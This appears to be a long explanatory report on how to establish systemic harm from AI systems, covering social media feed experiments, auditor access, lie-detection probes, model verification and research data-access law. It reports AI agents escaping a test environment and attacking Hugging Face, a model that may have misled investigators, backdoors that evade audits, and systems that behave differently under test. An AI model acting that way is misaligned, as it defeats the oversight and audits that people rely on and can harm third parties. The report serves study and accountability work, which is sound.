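Effects this small can still hurt many people. Suppose a feed worsens everyone's sleep by 0.01 standard deviations, sleep follows a bell curve, and doctors worry about people more than two standard deviations worse than average. Among 45 million users, the shift would push about 24,500 more people past that threshold. The two-minute nightly loss imagined earlier is somewhat easier to detect. If people's average sleep has a standard deviation of one hour, two minutes is 0.033 standard deviations, and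 a trial would need about 14,000 people per arm, whereas the student trial of social media limits had 67 people in total.

Elections raise the same problem. In another of the 2020 studies, researchers had people deactivate Facebook for six weeks before the vote. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that the estimated 2.6% shift in votes could tip an election. However, the shift was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

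### Experiments without the platform's consent

Tucker and Allen (2025) observe in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that testing a feed on real users normally requires the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give. In an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025, Piccardi and colleagues did without that cooperation by using a browser extension that intercepts the posts X sends to a user and reorders them before they appear.

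The researchers used a language model to score each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence, and targeted posts that showed at least four. After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved those posts far down some people's feeds for a week, cutting exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension inserted extra posts of this kind, raising exposure by 23%.

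Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But two separate groups moved in the predicted directions, and 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, so few could have been tailoring their answers to please the researchers. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to at least three years of the national trend in such feelings. Participants' anger and sadness also changed, but only while they were reading.

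A longer experiment suggests that such effects can last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to apply five alternative rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Among 9,386 people, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and support for partisan violence was not one of them. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, which probably reduced the measured effects.

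Researchers can also avoid relying on platforms' cooperation by using one that lets outsiders write the feed. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, researchers assigned 2,000 American partisans on Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the feed that ranked posts by engagement amplified toxic political content, while a version that gave less weight to extreme users reduced the amplification without spoiling people's experience.

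These experiments tested feeds that researchers had designed, whereas Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own feeds. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could randomly assign people to one and pay them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Across all the questions on policy and current events, their answers shifted 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to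 the chronological one had no comparable effect, with an estimate of 0.02 standard deviations. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

The accounts people followed help to explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more conservative activists and fewer news outlets. Some users began to follow those activists, and those follows remain when the algorithm is switched off. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people whom the researchers had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never been switched.

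This casts doubt on what the Meta experiments could show, since they too took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-time users of a language app to stop for a week. The users would still be fluent, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing.

The positive finding about X rests on about 1,200 people who had deliberately turned the algorithm off, since only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted this sample to match the other participants on age, education and similar traits, and the result held. But people who reject a default setting may differ in ways that no survey captures.

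### When everyone's feed changes

Each of these experiments altered the feeds of a few thousand people and left millions of others alone. This creates interference, in which one person's treatment affects another's outcome. A user with a chronological feed still sees what friends share, much of which they found through the algorithm. A teenager who gives up an app may gain little if the rest of the class stays on it.

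In the simplest model, a person's polarization depends on two things:

change in polarization = b × (own feed changed) + c × (share of all feeds changed)

An experiment on a small fraction of users compares people who differ only in their own feed, so it measures b, the effect of a person's own feed. Changing the feed for everyone adds c, the effect of other people's feeds, for a total of b + c. If b is 0.01 and c is 0.05, the experiment will measure 0.01, but the true effect on society will be six times as large. If c is −0.01, the experiment will still measure 0.01, but the total effect will be zero when the platform adopts the change for everyone.

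There are reasons to think c is often large. Politicians and influencers write for the audience the algorithm gives them, and giving a few thousand people a different feed won't change their style. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that measured a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. Solomon Messing of New York University has pointed out that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarize the network itself, an effect that a test of feed ranking doesn't measure. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarization further if a platform adopted them for everyone. That is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that interference can make even the direction of an estimate misleading.

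One remedy is to randomise whole communities, so that friends get the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no social media experiment that had done this fully. It needs a larger sample because people in a community resemble one another, so each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. With communities of 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.01 between members' scores, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations would then take about 1.7 million people per arm. Even a trial of that size wouldn't capture creators who write for a national audience.

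### What would justify a claim of systemic harm

No single study can establish that an AI system has affected a whole society. A convincing case would combine evidence from methods with different weaknesses, so that one flaw is unlikely to explain all the results.

Repeated experiments can establish that a design feature affects individuals. Natural experiments can come closer to measuring its effect on a population. They use events outside researchers' control, such as broadband reaching one district years before another, to compare places with more and less social media. Everyone in a district, including a person's friends, gets the change together. Bak-Coleman and colleagues find that these studies fairly consistently show social media increasing hate crimes, polarization and support for populists, and lowering trust. However, broadband brings many other changes besides social media, and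 once every district has it, researchers can no longer compare districts with and without it.

There is contrary evidence at this level too. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 polarization in the US grew most among the groups least likely to be online. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that social media is a primary cause of polarization among three common misperceptions. Social media could still contribute to polarization, and a company's share of responsibility would depend on how much it contributes.

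Internal company data could settle much of this. A platform can run an experiment with 157,000 people per arm, and it knows the date of every change to its algorithm. Paul Barrett and Justin Hendrix argue in Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* that none of the studies published with Meta is substantial enough to counter evidence from inside the company. In Jackson's account of such evidence, internal messages described proportional demotion as highly effective at reducing harm, and Facebook dropped some limits on groups after an internal study found that the limits reduced growth too much. However, outsiders see such records mostly through leaks, and people who leak documents have little reason to choose reassuring ones.

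Research on X's "community notes", fact-checks that users write and attach to posts, shows how experiments, models and observational studies can be combined to measure an effect across a whole platform. Experiments found that a note makes people share a post much less. Researchers put that reduction into a model of how posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 election. The model predicted little change in overall exposure to misinformation, because popular accounts' posts travel widely before a note appears. Observational studies later confirmed that notes came too late to reduce engagement with misinformation by much.

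By this standard, there is strong evidence that engagement-based feeds change what people see. There is also good evidence that they can shift some individuals' political views, though it comes from a few platforms in one country. It remains unproven whether they have made American society as a whole more polarized.

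## How much access an auditor needs

How much access auditors need depends on what they are trying to find out. An applicant exposed iTutorGroup's age limit using the same form as everyone else, while a researcher studying how a feed affects a whole population needs records that only the platform holds. Most audits require something between the two. Some laws now give researchers a right to data, but most auditors see only what the company agrees to show them.

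### From outputs to staff

Suppose an employer uses a hiring filter built on a machine-learning model. Each kind of access would tell an auditor something different about it:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Decisions on chosen inputs | Whether changing an applicant's age changes the decision |
| Scores | The number behind each decision | Whether older applicants fail narrowly or by a wide margin |
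| Internals | The model's workings, and the ability to retrain it | Whether the model infers age from other details |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Whether past hiring in the data already favoured the young |
| Documents | Code, design notes and internal test results | Whether the developer knew about the gap before launch |
| Logs | Records of the filter in use | Whom it rejected, and how many |
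| Staff | Conversations with the people who built or run it | Why the developer chose one cutoff over another |

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs has black-box access. Grey-box access adds scores or other partial information. White-box access covers all the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for information such as training data and design documents. This access is separate from the other levels, because an auditor can have a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on, or read every design document without running the model. Documents matter especially in a negligence claim, because the claim depends partly on what the company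 knew, which no test of the model can reveal.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues point out that a language model accepts practically any text, so an auditor has to guess which texts matter. Testing can show that a fault exists but can't prove that there is none. Auditors are especially likely to miss backdoors, hidden flaws that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

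Black-box results can also mislead. A system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the bias. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. If an operator later removed the filter, the system might be much less safe than the audit suggested.

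With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose developers kept the internals secret, began as attacks on open models. Casper and colleagues also give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. A black-box auditor can only look for pandering in conversations, while a white-box auditor can check whether the model's activations encode whether a user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, the model can hardly tailor its answers to the user's politics.

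Auditors also benefit from outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data and the company's internal test results. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who has seen the company's test results can concentrate on what the company did not test.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works on any kind of system, carries less risk than deeper access, and measures what the system does. They also ask when an auditor needs more, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears. The weakness in Casper and colleagues' case is that they mostly survey techniques, some of which they describe as imperfect and still in development. They show that white-box auditors can do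 more, but they don't measure how much better the resulting audits are.

### Trade secrets, privacy and copying

Companies have reasons to refuse access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to rivals. Safeguards under discussion include having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. However, evaluators may need the information a company most wants to protect in order to judge a risk.

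Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing logs and training data than to sharing weights. A hiring filter's logs contain applicants' work histories and perhaps information about their disabilities. Stripping out personal details protects the applicants, but it can remove the age or race data the auditor needs to examine.

AI companies worry about copying even when outsiders can see only a model's outputs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies sharing information to detect competitors who extract results from their models to catch up. An auditor who sends a few thousand queries is probably a minor threat by comparison, but a company that blocks suspicious bulk querying may block auditors too.

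Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks. A remote interface could let auditors run white-box tests without copying the weights. Some test results would still allow an outsider to reconstruct parts of the model, so someone would have to rule on disputed requests. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Finally, contracts could require auditors to keep what they learn confidential, as they do for financial auditors. Employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

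Casper and colleagues also mention that companies may resist deeper access because it could expose poor performance or careless risk management, and so lead to legal liability. Even a perfectly secure audit would not remove this concern.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

Deeper access is hard to get, so it matters how much it improves an audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured this by simulating three audits. Cen had earlier defended black-box access as the minimum.

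The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They trained it on cases where they knew the right answer and tested it on new ones. They varied what the probe could access in the audited model, how many queries it got, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had, as a stand-in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. To find out how much of one resource could replace another, they drew lines joining the combinations that scored equally well.

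| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do the model's average predictions differ between two groups? | Is the reported answer really the model's answer to this input? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Audited models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, score, three hidden layers | Prediction, score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
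| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. The probes saw the layers nearest the output first.

**Fairness gaps.** The number of queries and computing power mattered most. For all but the smaller probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and fuller access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, which the auditor can already see. For the hiring filter from earlier, with its overall pass rate of 27%, the standard error of the measured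 gap is about 0.44 with two applicants from each group and about 0.09 with 50 from each.

**Manipulated answers.** In the second audit, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. The researchers chose a substitute close to the real input for which the model made the opposite prediction with similar confidence. They measured how well the probe detected these manipulations using AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.

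With only the model's predictions, the probe reached about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Averaged over all query and size settings, access to the model's score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The average with full access was only about 0.69, but it includes probes with very few queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

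**Lies.** For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used recorded conversations in which a hidden instruction told a language model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

The probe scored higher with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92 on average) than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). With 3,000 transcripts and one layer it reached 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Results varied by model, however. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little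 access for another.

Even with full access and all the data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. When the lie was to pick a different answer from the one the model gives in neutral conditions, the probes did no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Extra transcripts often made results on new kinds of lie slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model under orders to lie, which is of little use when a model lies for some other reason.

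That drop matters more for real audits than the high scores do, because a probe needs labelled examples of lies, and an auditor looking for undocumented deception won't have any. Goyal and colleagues say that their method is for researchers in controlled settings, and that a better-designed probe might do more with the same access. The classifiers were also tiny, with five inputs each. Still, the study supports settling the audit's question before negotiating access. An auditor calculating impact ratios for a hiring filter should probably ask for more cases rather than the weights, but one who suspects that the company is doctoring its answers needs deeper access to the system.

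The experiment did not include access to documents, training data or staff. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### Negotiated access at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three people to investigate, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their terms.

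The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company set the dates they could examine and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or the company's own investigation. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They could ask for data but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves.

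OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and cut some detail about how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

In other respects the access was unusually deep. The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The original plan allowed only two days and about 285 selected records. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and eventually gave them a much broader set, and they significantly revised their report. Their account would have been weaker if the inquiry had ended after two days, and only OpenAI could decide to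 extend it.

The investigators disclosed other limits. They had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admitted that this influenced their judgement when they drafted the report and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

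The narrow scope makes the independent team's work less useful for judging liability. OpenAI disclosed in its own report that it didn't know about the breach until a week afterwards, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A court hearing a negligence case would want to know whether the company's monitoring was adequate, but the independent team had no mandate to investigate that.

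Goyal and colleagues cite the inquiry as a sign that auditors have little authority, even after a serious incident. Three weeks after the report, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for full editorial control, several evaluation organisations per company and openness about the terms of access. The August inquiry was fairly open about its terms of access but did not give the investigators full editorial control. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that access must come with control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. The investigators chose their own methods, but they shared control of the scope and the published text with OpenAI and had no right to return.

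However, nobody was forcing OpenAI to give the outside reviewers access, and if they had insisted on better terms, there might have been no outside account. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised something similar. Yet Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that its established evaluators decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). OpenAI said it removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports.

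Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers their access well short of the employee-level access OpenAI had pledged. A company can also decline outside testing. For example, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a British safety institute.

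Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it. Better terms of access would not solve this problem, since even an auditor who works on site and can read every document needs a standard to audit against.

### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

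Even a thorough audit is of little use if the system tested differs from the one the company gives its customers. The difference may have an innocent cause, since companies often update their software. An auditor can check for it in several ways, which vary in cost.

**Unannounced sampling** is the simplest method. The auditor sends queries through ordinary accounts at unpredictable times and compares the answers with those from the audited version. If 1% of answers come from a different system, and the auditor can recognise them, 300 random queries have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The queries are almost the only expense, but platforms often forbid test accounts. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to compare patterns over many answers.

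**User-side data** comes from people who share the decisions or feeds they received, as users of X did by installing a browser extension that recorded their feeds. If a filter has an impact ratio of 0.95 in the audit but 0.80 among real applicants, either the system or the mix of applicants differs. The auditor can find out which by running the real applicants' applications through the audited version and comparing each decision with the original, but this requires the complete original inputs.

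**A cryptographic commitment** records the exact version of a model. The company publishes a short digital fingerprint calculated from the model's file, and any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. Publishing it costs the company almost nothing and reveals nothing useful about the model. An auditor with the file can confirm that it matches the fingerprint, but a match doesn't prove that the company uses that file to answer customers.

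**A zero-knowledge proof** can supply the missing link. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe how this works for AI models. The company rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, C, and proves that it knows secret weights w for which

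C(x, w) = y

Here x could be an applicant's data and y the filter's decision. The proof uses lookup tables for steps that are hard to express as additions and multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. If the proof also ties the weights w to the published fingerprint, the applicant knows that the approved model made this decision from this data, even though the company keeps the weights secret.

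The proof does not show that the model is fair or that the applicant's data was accurate. Researchers have built similar systems that prove that a model meets a fairness measure, or prove facts about its training data, but someone still has to decide which measure the law requires.

The main drawback is that generating a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore recommend full proofs for audits on demand and discuss less demanding substitutes for other uses. Special chips can confirm which software they run, if the auditor trusts the hardware. Proving only a random sample of decisions cuts the computing per request by orders of magnitude. If a company had to prove one decision in 1,000, it would have a 95% chance of being caught after swapping 3,000 decisions, but only an 18% chance after swapping 200, roughly the number of people iTutorGroup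 turned away. Sampling is therefore better at catching widespread substitution than harm to a small group.

Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning about software that behaves differently under test. The cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a fingerprint of the software would have matched. Researchers found the difference in emissions by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Language models can also recognise some tests, so an auditor who has verified a system's fingerprint still needs to sample its behaviour in normal use.

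## Laws that open systems to outside researchers

An auditor who samples a platform in normal use often has to break its terms of service. Lawmakers can protect researchers who collect data themselves, require companies to give data to approved researchers, or require companies to publish it. The EU's Digital Services Act does all three. The United States has mostly left the matter to its courts, which have given some protection to people who collect data.

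Researchers need data access laws more than they did a few years ago. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter, now X, withdrew its free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

### Collecting data without the company's permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and it lets companies sue violators. If breaking a website's terms counts as exceeding authorized access, an auditor would commit a crime by creating a fictitious job seeker on a site that bans false profiles. Christian Sandvig and three other academics wanted to create such profiles to test hiring sites for discrimination, and in 2016 they sued the government over the law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020),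 a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime under the act, and it dismissed the case as moot because the act did not criminalize the researchers' plans.

The Supreme Court narrowed the act nationwide a year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was entitled to use for his work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because people break this part of the law by entering files or databases that are closed to them, not by misusing ones that are open to them. The Court did not decide whether a written rule is enough to close a database or whether a technical barrier such as a password is needed. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had broken a website's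 terms, but a later administration can change that policy, and it does not prevent companies from suing.

A researcher who scrapes public pages or sets up a few test accounts is therefore unlikely to face prosecution. Contract law is the bigger danger. hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, won an appeal over the hacking law in April 2022. By the end of the year, it had lost to LinkedIn on the claim that it breached the site's terms of service, and had accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

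A platform can also shut researchers out without going to court. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory. Thousands of volunteers installed its browser extension, which recorded the political ads Facebook showed them and how advertisers had targeted them. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its ad archive. Facebook said the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and cited a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that those people were advertisers. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and recommended it, and an FTC official wrote that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Neither side sued, so the dispute set no legal precedent.

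In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts for a report on accounts Twitter had reinstated. X claimed that the group's work had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, partly under a California law against suits that punish speech. X had sued for breach of contract, but the losses it claimed came from what the group published, not from the scraping. X appealed. Even if the ruling stands, it doesn't make scraping lawful, and a platform that sought damages only for the load on its servers might do better. The group also had to pay for eight months of litigation before it won, which a doctoral student could not afford.

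*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies voluntarily protect outside researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend the researcher's account, and either lets an outside body such as a university approve researchers in advance or gives them a proper way to appeal. Several companies had already made similar promises to people looking for security flaws, but generally not to people testing for bias or harmful answers.

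More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposed safe harbour for good-faith research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from the ban on bypassing technical locks, because it found that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own services. This strengthens the case for a safe harbour, but the proposal still depends on each company's consent, and a company could exclude critics it dislikes by defining "good faith" narrowly.

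### Asking a regulator for internal data

Researchers can't scrape what a platform never displays, such as its internal experiments or the posts its software demoted. Article 40(4) of the DSA gives them a way to ask for it. The procedure, as set out in Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from the Irish regulator, works as follows:

1. Researchers apply through an online portal, with a separate application for each platform. They can send it to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The first can only give an opinion. The second decides, and for most of the largest platforms that means Ireland.
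2. Within 80 working days, the deciding regulator either approves the researchers and sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data, or explains why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.
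4. The researchers get the data in the way the request specifies. The platform may transfer files to them, or they may have to work in a secure environment from which they can't copy anything.

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, were among the first to try it. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's presidential election of 2024. Their three-person team asked for public posts that TikTok's own research tool failed to deliver, and for non-public data, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don't succeed*, list the five conditions they failed, which leaves two that they apparently met:

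| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Failed: documents not in an official language of the regulator |
| Independence from commercial interests | Failed: not enough detail |
| Disclosure of funding | Apparently met |
| Data security, data protection and confidentiality | Failed: not enough proof |
| Data and time frames necessary and proportionate | Failed: not enough justification |
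| Research into systemic risks in the EU and platforms' measures against them | Apparently met |
| Free publication of the results | Failed: unclear what they would publish, given data protection |

The regulator rejected the application for lack of proof and does not seem to have objected to its subject. The applicants had fallen short on proof even though they worked full time at universities and had used the same data management standards that had won them research grants. Two of them had also taken part in a pilot exercise on the procedure. The team concluded that an application is a legal filing that a platform could challenge in court, and that it needs support from a university's lawyers and security staff. They also blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published guidance.

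Others have not done noticeably better. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reported that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained data but that regulators were getting closer, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). When Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS spoke on the subject in Hamburg on 16 September, almost eleven months after the portal opened, regulators had still approved none, as *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) noted. By December 2026, Article 40(4) had a detailed procedure and a queue of applicants, but it had not led to any published study that could count as evidence of harm.

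Applying is difficult partly because researchers have to justify a request for data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these highly superficial. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that researchers may not know enough to specify precisely what they need, which makes it easy to find their requests disproportionate. Funding is another obstacle. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which funders want researchers to have data access before they award a grant, but researchers without a grant can't pay for the months of work it takes to apply for access.

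Goanta and Iamnitchi still defend the strict access requirements because the data concerns some of Europe's most sensitive weaknesses. They are probably right about records of what individual users watched or reported. Requiring the same security plan from someone who asks for moderation guidelines seems harder to justify.

### Public data and the case against X

Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and like counts. Researchers apply directly to the company and don't need a university post or prior vetting by a regulator. They must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and use only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. The process should be quicker without a regulator, but each company judges applications from researchers who may criticize it.

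The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) imposed the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million, on X for three breaches: misleading "verified" checkmarks, a defective advertisement archive and obstruction of researchers. The obstruction of researchers accounted for €40 million. According to Marsh and Seiling's account of the findings in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026), X had no defined process for assessing researchers' applications for the first five months and approved none. In May 2024 it was accepting 4.7% of them. Three employees handled applications part time. X sometimes took more than a month to answer researchers but required them to answer its questions within two weeks.

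The Commission's reasoning settles points on which X and other platforms had been vague. A platform can't charge researchers in a way that restricts their access, or reject them because they have no affiliation or live outside the EU. It also can't require a study to look only at the EU, so someone comparing elections around the world to understand threats to European ones still qualifies.

The Commission held that eligible researchers may scrape public data without asking permission, and that a contract term forbidding this directly contradicts Article 40(12). This protection resembles the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted from AI companies, except that it comes from a statute. A platform can still block a scraper it detects, and the researcher then has to show eligibility. Nobody has tested whether the rule would protect an American academic whom X sued for breach of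 contract in Texas.

Researchers have also enforced the article in court. In February 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, access to public data on Hungary's election of 12 April. The access had no quota and ran until 30 June, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). The court overturned a lower court's ruling and held that German judges could hear the case even though X has its EU base in Ireland (MLex, *X ordered to provide data access under DSA to researchers*, 2026). The order came eight weeks before the vote, whereas an application for internal data could have taken 16 weeks to produce a first answer. However, the EU's courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the act (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), so courts in other countries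 may decide differently.

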